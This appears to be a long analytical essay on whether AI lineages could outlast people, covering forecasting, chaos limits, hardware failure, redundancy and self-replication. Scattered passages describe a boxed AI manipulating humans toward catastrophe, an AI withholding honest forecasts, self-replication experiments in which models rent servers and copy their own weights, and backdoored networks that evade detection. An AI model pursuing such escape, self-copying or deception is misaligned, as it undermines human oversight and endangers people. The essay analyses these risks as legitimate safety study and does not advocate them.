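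Speed matters for survival because analysis uses up warning time. If a danger is ten days away and a human team needs seven days to recognise it, the team has three days left to respond. An AI that reaches the same conclusion in half an hour has nearly all ten. It can also watch thousands of possible dangers that no human team would have time to examine.

However, tournament questions don't much resemble the events that could end a species or an AI lineage. Most of them resolve within months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest time horizons. Alexander points out that there is less evidence on how AI forecasters handle long-term, society-wide or very strange events. He supports a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI. When two AI forecasters put its chances at 1 and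 2.2 per cent, he decided that the question was probably outside their competence. He admits that this looks bad when he is urging others to trust them.

AI has moved further ahead in hurricane forecasting. Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones (AFP, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that up to 6 September the model had predicted that season's storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 per cent at five days. It only matched the official forecasts on storm strength. An extra day's warning could allow the town that needs 60 hours to evacuate to get everyone out.

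### Is there any room above people?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error" because the events themselves are partly random, and that people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. They added that the prediction was hard to make precise because people have minor, well-known weaknesses such as poor calibration (events they give a 70 per cent chance may not happen 70 per cent of the time).

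The prediction has held so far, since the Metaculus table does not show the bots meaningfully outperforming the professionals. But a tie is a poor test of it, because improving bots would have to match the professionals before surpassing them. The bots' score rose from −20.0 to −1.25 in about a year, and the further change to −0.26 is too small to show whether they are still improving. In July, Alexander expected the answer to be clear within two years.

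The comparison also doesn't fully separate people from machines. De Neufville notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and to supplement their own analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor had roughly this partnership in mind, but it means that some of the human forecasters' skill in 2026 may come from AI.

In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), Daniel Reeves argues that AI will become only slightly better at forecasting than the best humans, because most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. A game between two top teams, for example, is close to a coin toss, however carefully a forecaster reads the players' Twitter feeds. In a 2010 study, Reeves and his colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models of American football, baseball and box-office takings, and found only slight differences.

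Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that sport is a bad guide because leagues deliberately make their games unpredictable. They use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams, since few people would watch a sport with predictable winners. In Reeves's sports data, markets beat a flat guess of 50 per cent by 0.04 on the Brier scale. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters beat the equivalent guess by 0.13. People have therefore already found about three times as much predictable structure in world events as the sports results would suggest, and there may be more.

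He then estimated how much more by assuming that AI would improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance had improved on its predecessor. His test case is an event that will happen, but to which a market of skilled forecasters gives a 50 per cent chance.

| If AI's gain over the best people equals | The best possible AI would on average say |
|---|---|
| The gain of prediction markets over simple statistical models | 54 per cent |
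| The gain of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over professional superforecasters | 56 per cent |
| The gain of chess computers over top human players | 62 per cent |

Alexander himself calls these napkin calculations, and he puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70 per cent. Even the highest of them falls far short of foreknowledge. A trader who knew that a 50 per cent market should be at 62 would get rich, but an agent deciding whether to leave the path of something lethal would do the same thing at either probability. Alexander also expects benefits from noticing dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, which is where better forecasts are most likely to change what a survivor does.

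Even if forecasting has a ceiling, Reeves expects AI to eventually become far better than people at most other things. Narayanan and Kapoor treat forecasting as typical of tasks in which people are already near the limit, but he thinks it is the exception. He compares them to someone who concludes that superintelligence won't matter because it can't beat humans at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure chance. If he is right, machines could have only a slight advantage on premise 1 but an enormous one in the engineering that premises 2 and 3 require.

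### How chaos limits a forecast

Tournaments show how good forecasters are now, but they can't show how good a forecaster could ever become. For some systems, mathematics can. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. An error of size ε at the start becomes roughly

εe^(λt)

after a time t, where λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. A forecast is useful until its error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, δ. Setting εe^(λt) equal to δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

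T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

This limit is severe because measuring the starting state k times more precisely multiplies δ/ε by k but adds only (1/λ) ln k to the horizon. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call these logarithmic returns. For each extra day of warning, a forecaster has to multiply the precision of its measurements by the same factor again.

Jeffrey Heninger analyzed a simplified game of pinball as an example for AI Impacts, a research group. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between two disks is 5 cm. The ball's motion follows simple geometry, so any difficulty in predicting it comes from not knowing exactly where the ball starts.

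Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance b from the centre. It hits the rim at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. If the player's value for b is wrong by a small amount db, the value for θ is wrong by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived, so the error in its new direction is twice as large, 2dθ. After crossing the gap to the next disk, the ball is off course by at least

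2L dθ = (2L/(R cos θ)) db

Since cos θ is never more than 1, this is at least (2L/R) db, or 5 db, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ m across. An error that starts at that size grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or about 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that the player expects to hit the centre might miss the disk altogether. In the horizon formula, λ is ln 5 per bounce and δ is 2 cm. Each row of the table below starts with an error a thousand times smaller than the row above it, but extends the prediction by only about four bounces.

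| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m, about one atom | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹³ m, a thousandth of an atom | 16.2 |

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, even in theory. He bases this on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which the more precisely a particle's position is determined, the less certain its velocity becomes. But the principle doesn't imply so low a limit. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the best compromise between position and velocity would leave an error of only about 10⁻¹⁷ m, so an ideal player on a perfect board could predict about 22 bounces. The atoms in a real board's surfaces jiggle with heat, so something like Heninger's limit probably applies in practice. The exact number hardly matters for his argument, because even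 a starting position ten million times more precise would add only ten bounces.

The same reasoning applies to the weather. Heninger and Johnson note that detailed simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than the historical average for the place and date. The advance in hurricane forecasting falls well within those ten days. It shows that earlier three-day forecasts could still be improved, but it gives no reason to expect a reliable forecast of where a storm will land three months ahead.

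A forecaster may also be unable to work out its own horizon. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) combines the formula with results from logic on what a computer program can prove about itself, and argues that no forecasting program can calculate its own maximum horizon for every possible environment. Particular cases can be much easier. Heninger estimated the horizon for pinball with school trigonometry, and weather forecasters estimate theirs by comparing old forecasts with what happened. A machine that plans using a long forecast would need some such check, because the forecast may look just as convincing after it has stopped being accurate.

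### Which plans and hazards this affects

Chaos rules out plans that depend on predicting a long series of sensitive events exactly. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one such plan, in which a boxed AI makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice, which affects the next person they meet, and so on until somebody builds the factories that kill everyone. At some point in the chain, the AI would have to predict something unpredictable.

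Chaos may also make it harder to manipulate people by simulating them. Where neural activity is chaotic, small differences typically grow in less than a second, so even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original in detail. But manipulation seldom needs that much detail. Advertisers and fraudsters rely on rough knowledge of how people tend to react, and a machine could know those tendencies much better than they do. AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is predictable and that a superintelligence might be better at persuasion, but suggests that the upper limit could be fairly low.

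Many hazards are not chaotic on the timescale that matters. The slow churning of rock inside the earth may be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks errors in predicting it are unlikely to grow significantly in less than 100,000 years. Volcanoes usually give signs before they erupt, so better instruments and analysis could improve the warnings. Earthquakes are harder to predict because conditions inside a fault are difficult to measure and rock breaks suddenly. Astronomers can calculate the paths of most large asteroids far enough ahead to be useful.

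Even in a chaotic system, the averages may be predictable. For example, nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Bergen on a given day next year, but it rains there often enough that an umbrella would be a good purchase. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such patterns. They add that in some systems the averages themselves change unpredictably, so this ability would not help much there.

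Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use a related argument to suggest that people could keep up with superintelligent AI in running companies and countries. They think intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less with long-term ones, where everyone relies on rules of thumb. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts doubts their conclusion. Chief executives may be selected partly for charisma, which would explain the data equally well, and finding good rules of thumb also takes intelligence. Extra intelligence may help less with long-term goals, but it probably still helps.

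### Replies to the argument from chaos

Critics have objected that the argument would also have ruled out what humans have achieved. If planning requires prediction, and much of the world is chaotic, then it seems that no intelligent agent could achieve very much. But humans have settled almost every habitat on land and travelled to the moon in that same chaotic world, so the argument can't rule out something better than humans.

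This refutes the crude version of the argument, but not Heninger's. He claims that particular skills have ceilings, and he explains how people can still be good at pinball. Professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them. This keeps the ball out of the chaotic part of the board, so they don't have to predict its motion there, which nobody can do.

His explanation leads to a better objection, which is that a planner can do the same in the rest of the world. People built roofs without being able to forecast the weather perfectly. City planners try to keep traffic flowing so that they don't have to predict how a jam will develop. Engineers can even stabilize some chaotic systems. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, swings unpredictably if left alone, but rapid vibration of its pivot can hold it upright.

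Control can be much easier than prediction, as in pinball. To predict where the ball will be after 12 bounces to within 2 cm, a player must know its starting position to within less than the width of an atom. If the player can instead measure the ball and correct its course after every bounce, errors grow for only one bounce at a time, so a precision of 4 mm is enough to keep control indefinitely. AI Impacts makes the same point about the weather, which people can influence a little by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust the seeding every day as new errors appear.

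This kind of control needs equipment on site, energy to run it, and someone or something to maintain it. The claim that a machine could survive by steering the world therefore depends on premises 2 and 3. If the machine loses contact with what it controls, its prediction errors start growing again.

Critics also point out that nobody has shown that humans have already found most of the predictable structure in the world. Chaos theory proves that some outcomes can't be predicted, such as the position of a pinball after 50 bounces, but it doesn't show that people have found all the patterns that can be. Hurricane forecasters had not, since a new model gained a day of lead time over older ones. The Metaculus results are compatible with a limit near human level in geopolitics, but they don't establish one. This objection leaves the size of the machine's possible advantage open, so it can't show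 that the advantage is large.

### Opponents who react

A forecast about governments or companies can change what they do, because they respond to one another's moves. The weather does not respond to people's preparations; as Brenner puts it, "Carrying an umbrella won't keep it from raining." But a forecast that an enemy will attack by the northern road may lead the defender to block that road, and so lead the enemy to take the southern one. The danger may even be greatest where an attack looks least likely, because the defender has not prepared there.

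Opponents also hide and fake evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States stopped flying its U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, the CIA's analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union had never done anything similar, and wrongly concluded that it had not placed offensive missiles there. Brenner thinks a system trained only on the past would tend to make the same mistake. A more intelligent system might be better at noticing what was missing, but it would still not have the photographs.

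A weaker player can sometimes make prediction useless by choosing at random. In a game where one player hides a coin in one hand and the other guesses which hand, the hider can pick the hand by tossing a fair coin. The guesser will then be right half the time, however intelligent it is. Someone fleeing a much cleverer pursuer could also toss a coin to choose between two equally good routes.

Few real conflicts are so even. A chess player who moved at random would lose quickly to a good computer. The computer doesn't need to predict each move, because it can find a strong reply to whatever the player does. A more intelligent side can win such a contest even when it predicts its opponent poorly, if it has better options and works out how to use them. Acting at random protects the weaker side only if some of its options are good.

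An advantage in prediction can also shrink as rivals gain the same ability. One company founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. When Alexander asked whether it could do so again in the next seven months, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar AIs were beginning to compete for the rest. Brenner expects the same in national security, with AI systems competing against adversaries' systems as well as one another.

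### The size of the advantage

The survival formula from the fossil record gives a way to put these pieces together. If something faces a constant yearly risk of destruction μ, it lasts 1/μ years on average. Suppose that it foresees a share s of the dangers in time, and that a share a of those it foresees are ones it can avoid. Its risk falls to μ(1 − sa), so its average survival time rises to

1/(μ(1 − sa))

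Suppose people foresee 60 per cent of the dangers in time and a machine foresees 80 per cent, a large advantage by the standard of any forecasting tournament so far. If both could avoid everything they foresaw, people would still face 40 per cent of the original risk and the machine 20 per cent, so the machine would last twice as long. If they could avoid only half of what they foresaw, the remaining risks would be 70 and 60 per cent, and the machine would last about 17 per cent longer. If they could avoid only a tenth, the machine would last about 2 per cent longer.

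These shares are invented, and real dangers change over time and are not all equally easy to foresee. But the example shows why better prediction can be decisive for one agent and almost useless for another. It helps most when an agent can already deal with nearly every danger it foresees. An AI that cannot replace its own cooling pump is far from that point, and people who forecast slightly worse but can make repairs could easily outlast it.

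AI's lead in foresight may also be smaller than a direct comparison with people suggests, because people can use AI forecasters too. Anyone could have asked Alexander's question about colds for $8. This would narrow the gap as long as people had access to the best forecasting systems and those systems answered honestly. An AI that was itself the danger would have a reason to withhold its best forecasts, and people would have to rely on other systems or their own judgement.

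## Copying, repair and error correction

People use "self-repair" for three different abilities, and today's AI systems are good at only the first, which is restoring software. If a fault corrupts an AI's running program, another computer can load a saved copy and carry on. The second is replacing a broken part, such as a data centre's cooling pump, which takes a spare, tools and something with hands. The third is healing, in which a damaged material closes its own cracks, as skin does. A perfect copy of a file is useless without a working machine to run it, so premise 2 of the successor argument is less convincing when these abilities are considered separately.

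*Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from faults in AI training, separates failures that a restart can fix from those that need a reset, a repair or a new part. The share that a restart can fix varies a lot. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In a separate study with 256 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, restarting the training processes resolved 73 per cent.

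The remaining failures need a person to attend to the machine, and waiting for that person can be the slowest part of recovery. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips whose software handled most failures without calling an operator. Between March and July 2025, the longest time a large job ran without failing rose from 24 to 80 hours. But the time needed to repair a machine depended mainly on when outside technicians could service it.

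Self-healing materials are at a much earlier stage. Chemists have made plastics that release glue from tiny capsules when they crack, and others whose bonds re-form when warmed. In 2025, engineers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln demonstrated an artificial muscle that detects a puncture electrically and heats the spot until the plastic seals. A team at Columbia University showed the same year that robots built from magnetic bars could grow by attaching more bars. But people had made the bars, and neither method would repair a burnt-out memory chip, because its working parts are far too small.

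Humans have the opposite strengths, since their bodies heal themselves but nobody can restore a person from a saved copy.

### Ageing and replacement

Healing doesn't stop people from ageing. An adult's yearly risk of death roughly doubles every eight years, so a risk of 0.1 per cent at age 30 becomes about 1.6 per cent at 62 and 26 per cent at 94. Machines wear out too, but technicians can replace each part as it fails, so a well-kept machine may be a century old with no part older than ten years. If its yearly risk of destruction stayed at 0.1 per cent, it would last 1,000 years on average.

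Repair doesn't always make a machine as good as new. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes how engineers cut their cluster's daily hardware failure rate from 2 to 0.1 per cent, mostly by tackling recurring faults. They also found that servers that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so they left these out of large jobs.

Although ageing puts a person at a disadvantage against a maintained machine, it doesn't disadvantage humanity against an AI lineage. A machine that outlives all its original parts is more like a town than a body. A town doesn't become frailer as its residents age, because new people replace those who die, and the human species renews itself in the same way.

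### How often the hardware fails

Replacing failed parts takes a lot of work in an AI cluster. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still have its first failure within half an hour. Five years is about 44,000 hours, so with 100,000 links, one would fail about every 26 minutes.

Measurements from Meta are consistent with this. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs, in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. That is one interruption per server every 14 months, but the job needed all of its thousands of servers to work at the same time. Hardware caused 78 per cent of the interruptions, and faulty GPU memory was the most common single cause. The table also includes figures for Meta's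 other clusters, taken from *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026).

| GPUs in one job | Average time between interruptions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | About 3 hours | 419 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 |
| About 100,000 | 18 minutes | Salpekar and colleagues' estimate |
| 131,072 | About 14 minutes | Projection from other Meta clusters |

When a model was trained on 100,000 GPUs, restarting after failures took up to 10 of every 18 minutes, leaving as little as 44 per cent of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues then divided the job among several groups of GPUs, each holding a copy of the model. When a GPU failed, only its group stopped, and that group later caught up using a copy from another group. This raised the share of time spent training to 80 per cent.

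These figures make AI look more fragile than it is once training has finished. One bad chip can halt a training job, whereas a company running thousands of copies of a finished model loses only the copies on the failed machine. Broken hardware still accumulates, though. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and many of these failures needed the vendor to repair them. At those rates, if every failure permanently removed a machine and none were replaced, between 5 and 30 per cent of the machines would still be working after five years. The next section covers where replacement chips would come from if there were no people.

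Some faults produce wrong results without stopping anything, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it was training its Gemini models. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had jumped to enormous values.

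ByteDance faced a similar problem on a larger scale. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that one of the company's systems, over three months on 9,600 GPUs, detected 38,236 failures that produced error signals and 5,948 that did not. The system found the silent failures by monitoring training statistics for sudden jumps, which appeared only after the failures had affected the model.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

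In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could give reliable answers when any of its parts might fail. His solution was to have several parts do the same work and let them vote. Suppose three units each give a wrong answer with probability p, and the system adopts the majority's answer. It fails if exactly two units are wrong, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are wrong, which has a probability of p³. Together, these come to

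3p² − 2p³

If three units each err independently 1 per cent of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, 34 times less often than a single unit. If three such trios then take a majority vote on their results, the final answer is wrong about once in 3.8 million attempts. Voting helps only if each unit is right more often than not. If each unit is wrong 60 per cent of the time, a trio is wrong about 65 per cent of the time.

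The device that counts the votes can also fail. If it makes one mistake in a thousand, the system can't do much better than that, no matter how many units feed it. Von Neumann therefore assumed that the voting devices were unreliable too, and duplicated them. He showed that the whole system could still be dependable as long as each part's error rate was low enough.

The extra hardware needed for this protection grows slowly with the size of the calculation. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether AI could make institutions permanent, explains that a calculation with w operations needs extra hardware in proportion to log(w) to keep its overall error rate constant. Squaring the number of operations therefore only doubles the extra hardware. Protecting stored data takes even fewer resources. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and if the file changes, recalculating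 it will almost certainly give a different number. Error-correcting codes add enough redundant data to reconstruct what was lost.

These methods have to be used thoroughly. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a 41-month study of 1.53 million disk drives, which recorded more than 400,000 cases in which data no longer matched its checksum. The controllers that manage groups of drives missed 30,000 of these cases, which only a later scan of the disks found.

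Voting and spare parts also don't remove the need for repair. Suppose units break permanently at a constant rate and last ten years on average. A trio that needs two working units lasts only 8.3 years on average, because it stops at the second failure and three units produce failures faster than one. The trio is much more reliable than a single unit at first but less reliable later. It stays more reliable only if something replaces each broken unit before another fails.

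### Spare copies and shared flaws

An AI that keeps copies of itself in ten places seems very hard to destroy. If each copy has a 0.1 chance of being lost in a year, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

This argument depends mostly on the copies being independent. A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that disables many copies at once. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines such failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, concluded from operating experience that they are an important reason safety systems are out of action when needed, because they can defeat designed-in redundancy.

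If c is the chance of a common-cause failure and p is the chance of losing any one copy separately, the chance of losing all n copies is

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

The table uses a p of 0.1 and a c of just 0.1 per cent.

| Copies | Chance of losing all, if losses are independent | Chance with a 0.1 per cent common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 10.1 per cent |
| 3 | 0.1 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 per cent |
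| 20 | 1 in 100 billion billion | 0.1 per cent |

With ten copies, the common cause makes total loss ten million times more likely. Copies beyond the first three or four hardly help, so the best way to improve the odds is to make the shared failure less likely.

Repair also matters over longer periods. If nobody replaced lost copies, the last of the ten would disappear after about 28 years on average. Restoring the full set every year would extend this to an average of ten billion years if losses were independent, but only about 1,000 years once the common cause is included.

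Copies of an AI have the same weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so an input that makes one copy fail will tend to make the others fail too. If each of three copies was wrong 1 per cent of the time and they always made the same mistakes, a majority vote would also be wrong 1 per cent of the time. The copies may also run on the same type of chip. In Meta's cluster, Salpekar and colleagues found that a growing number of storage drives had stopped accepting new data because of one bug in their built-in software.

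Software updates can spread a flaw even faster. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, recall that one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights, postponed operations and stopped bank payments, causing more than $5 billion in damage. That was an accident, but an attacker who found a similar flaw in software shared by every copy of an AI could choose the worst moment to exploit it.

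Using several different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. The correlation between the errors of each pair of models was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of this probably comes from the questions, since any forecaster will do badly on a surprising event, and some of the answers may have been in the training data. But the models also learned from much of the same internet text. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work that found a similar pattern outside forecasting, where systems built on the same pretrained components tended to reject the same people.

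An AI lineage could protect itself by using different chips, delaying updates at some sites and keeping a few copies offline. It could also vary the weights, but the "copies" would then be different systems and might have different goals. Human variation gives roughly similar protection. People share a basic design, so one disease can infect them all, but their genes and immune systems differ, which is one reason even the worst epidemics have left survivors.

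### Experiments in which AI copies itself

So far, engineers have done the copying. Several groups have tested whether AI systems could do it alone by obtaining computers, installing a working copy and keeping it running. According to Grey and Segerie's summary of results up to 2025, the models could do many of the separate tasks, including renting cloud servers and, where security was simple, copying their own weights. They failed at long sequences of them, struggled when something went wrong and could not set up copies that reliably kept running.

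Grey and Segerie thought these gaps might close within a few generations of models. They cite an estimate that an AI would need to handle tasks that take a skilled person weeks. At that point, GPT-5 could complete tasks of about two hours and 17 minutes half the time. In November 2026, METR, which makes these measurements, reported up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, doubling every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). If that continued, the figure would pass two 40-hour working weeks in about six months. This suggests that the older failures are a poor guide to what the newest models can do, although completing a long software task differs from staying in operation while people try to shut the AI down.

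A successful copy of an AI would still be running on someone else's hardware. It would survive only as long as people maintained that hardware and either didn't know the copy was there or didn't object to it.

The copying method also affects whether a lineage can evolve and how much ability it keeps. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several methods. Copying the file of weights takes little computing and is exact, so the copies can't evolve, because evolution needs inherited differences. A model can instead generate text for a new model to learn from. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained language models. After training on two billion tokens (pieces of words) for about two days on a rented chip, the new model beat guessing on standard tests by only about a third as much as the original did.

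In another experiment, Hintze had tiny models write out the program that would train their own offspring, and any mistakes became mutations. Hintze started a population of 100 with a deliberately poor copier. Over 16 generations, selection raised the share of offspring that were exact copies of their parents from 5.5 to 92 per cent, without anyone redesigning the models. But Hintze thinks large models are unlikely to evolve like this soon, because training each generation costs too much. They are also so big that people would easily notice them spreading.

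### Substrate-needs convergence

Some writers think that if an AI lineage could maintain its own hardware, copying and repair would eventually become a source of danger. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, developed an argument for this called substrate-needs convergence, where "substrate" means the physical material that a mind runs on. Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from him, has explained it in a series of posts.

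1. Physical parts wear out. Machinery that maintains itself for long enough must therefore make new parts, and run the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that this requires.
2. The replacements vary. No two pieces of hardware are exactly alike, the connections between parts change, and the software changes as it learns.
3. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that keep them running or lead to more of them. These variants become more common, even if nothing planned it.
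4. The system can correct variants whose effects it detects and recognises as errors. It misses effects that it can't measure or represent, so correction leaves behind the variants that escape it.
5. Machines and living things need different conditions. Making chips takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill people, and machines don't need oxygen or fresh water. As machinery reshapes the planet to suit its own upkeep, people can no longer live there.

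This argument is about what selection would favour, even in machinery designed to protect people, so no machine has to have the outcome as a goal. Instrumental convergence, by contrast, is about what an AI would plan to do. The selection here acts on parts and subsystems, while a later section covers competition between whole AI systems. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, limits the argument to fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems, so it doesn't apply to any AI that exists today.

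Most of the dispute is about step 4. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a nine-part summary of the argument, states this step as the claim that an AI would need more control to preserve its values than any system can have. The summary leaves the proof to others, and both critics and defenders in the discussion below it agree that the claim is the main crux.

Ellen's argument in *The Control Problem* compares two kinds of feedback, control and selection. To control something, a system senses what is happening, compares it with a model and acts to correct the difference. Its sensors, models and actions are all limited. Selection works through every physical effect that a part has on its surroundings, including unmeasured effects, so Ellen concludes that it operates over a much larger range than control can. He argues that greater intelligence wouldn't close the gap, because it requires more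 components, and the number of possible interactions between components grows much faster than the number of components.

Even if the range is larger, selection won't necessarily overcome error correction. Most of a machine's effects on the world have no bearing on whether anyone builds more of it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking individual air molecules, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. Similarly, an AI might keep the air breathable by monitoring it, even if the AI couldn't identify which of a billion components was polluting it.

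Ellen replies that machines can measure and control temperature and pressure, but that it is misleading to stop there, because human life depends on innumerable subtler conditions. That is true, although sick and dying people would themselves be a sign that something was wrong. The reply therefore depends on whether the monitoring system would still check for such signs, and still treat them as important, after many generations of replacement parts.

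### Checksums, backups and escape routes

Critics often reply that digital systems don't have to vary. One critic argued that error-correcting codes could keep the copies of a superintelligence practically free of corruption until the end of the universe. The copies could also check one another's entire software and shut down any that had changed. Without inherited changes, the copies could not evolve by selection.

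Ellen agrees that engineers can correct errors in individual bits very reliably. But those errors are precisely defined, as when a 0 becomes a 1, and it is much harder to say what counts as an error in a neural network that has just learned something, or in an economy of automated factories. A checksum can show that a model has changed since yesterday, but not whether it has learned a useful lesson or picked up a harmful habit, and restoring yesterday's file would erase either one.

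He also points out that inspection takes time, and a new component's effects may already be spreading in the meantime. Some flaws are also very hard to find. Someone can train a neural network to misbehave only when it receives a particular input, and no method reliably detects every such hidden behaviour.

Forethought is much more optimistic about long-term stability, but it agrees with part of this. Error correction guarantees that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. It doesn't prevent the system's goals from changing as a result of correct processing, such as learning about the world. The report suggests several remedies:

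- starting up an unchanged early version of the system to make important decisions;
- having systems that have changed little supervise those that have learned a lot;
- taking a majority vote among systems with slightly different experiences.

Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution run by AI could use such measures to practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid. This assumes that its builders gave the systems the intended goals.

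Each remedy has a weakness. Voting removes random drift, but if all the systems learn the same misleading thing from the same world, the majority will drift together, which is a common-cause failure in goals instead of hardware. Resets protect the original values by discarding experience, and in Le's model of copied knowledge, a lineage that learns nothing new gradually becomes wrong about its surroundings. Forethought describes an extreme case in which an institution stops all technological progress to keep its values fixed, and acknowledges that this might prevent it from leaving the earth in time.

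Other critics point out that small errors don't have to build up. People already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by using backups and safety margins, and a more intelligent operator should do this better. Ellen replies that backups work well in aircraft because the software isn't constantly rewriting itself. A defender of the argument also cites the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, even though two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. That aircraft landed safely, so the case shows both that controls miss errors and that one missed error needn't end in disaster.

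The argument might also not apply to an AI that moved to biological hardware, which would give it needs more like ours, or built its factories on other planets. Ellen answers that hardware made like living tissue would no longer be artificial and wouldn't have the same general abilities, partly because it would lose the standard parts that let any machine run the same code. Whether such hardware counts as artificial is a matter of definition and has little bearing on whether people would survive.

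His answer about other planets is better. Even if most of the machines left, any that stayed would have the earth's resources to themselves and would multiply, and they might end human civilisation within a few decades. The plan would work only if almost all the machines showed restraint. One critic offered India's sacred cows as a case of lasting restraint by a more intelligent species. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, and that cows need nearly the same environment as people do. The example shows that a culture can resist an obvious material incentive for a long time, but the cows' survival doesn't depend on every person in India showing restraint.

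An AI could enforce restraint with something like an immune system that finds and destroys runaway parts, as the body destroys most cancers. Ellen objects that immune systems evolved because they help their own bodies survive. A machine immune system that protected people would restrict the machines' growth, so selection would tend to remove it. This is a real problem if the system evolves freely, but selection has much less opportunity to act on the immune system if exact copies of it are stored and checked separately.

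Hintze's experiments provide some evidence for each side, though they involved tiny models and no hardware that had to maintain itself. In one set, the models copied their own weights with random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as harmful changes accumulated. Twelve others survived by disabling the line of code that introduced the changes, after which every child was identical to its parent. Selection had ended the variation that step 2 assumes will continue. In other experiments, anything that made no difference to a model's success decayed. One lineage carried 100 such facts, and after 300 rounds of copying it could correctly answer questions about only 84 of them. If people's safety made no difference to a machine's upkeep, the parts of the machine that protected them might decay similarly.

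### The 500-year estimate and what would survive

Landry estimates that selection among the parts of self-sufficient machinery would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the earth's ecosystems. By comparison, life existed for about 3.7 billion years before humans began to cause a mass extinction. The estimate rests on four reasons for expecting machines to change faster:

- they would start with working software and factories, whereas life started from scratch;
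- standard hardware lets new code spread without anyone rebuilding the machines;
- machines can produce new hardware in days to months, whereas people take decades to grow up;
- the earth is further from the conditions that machines need than from those that living things need, so machines would change it more.

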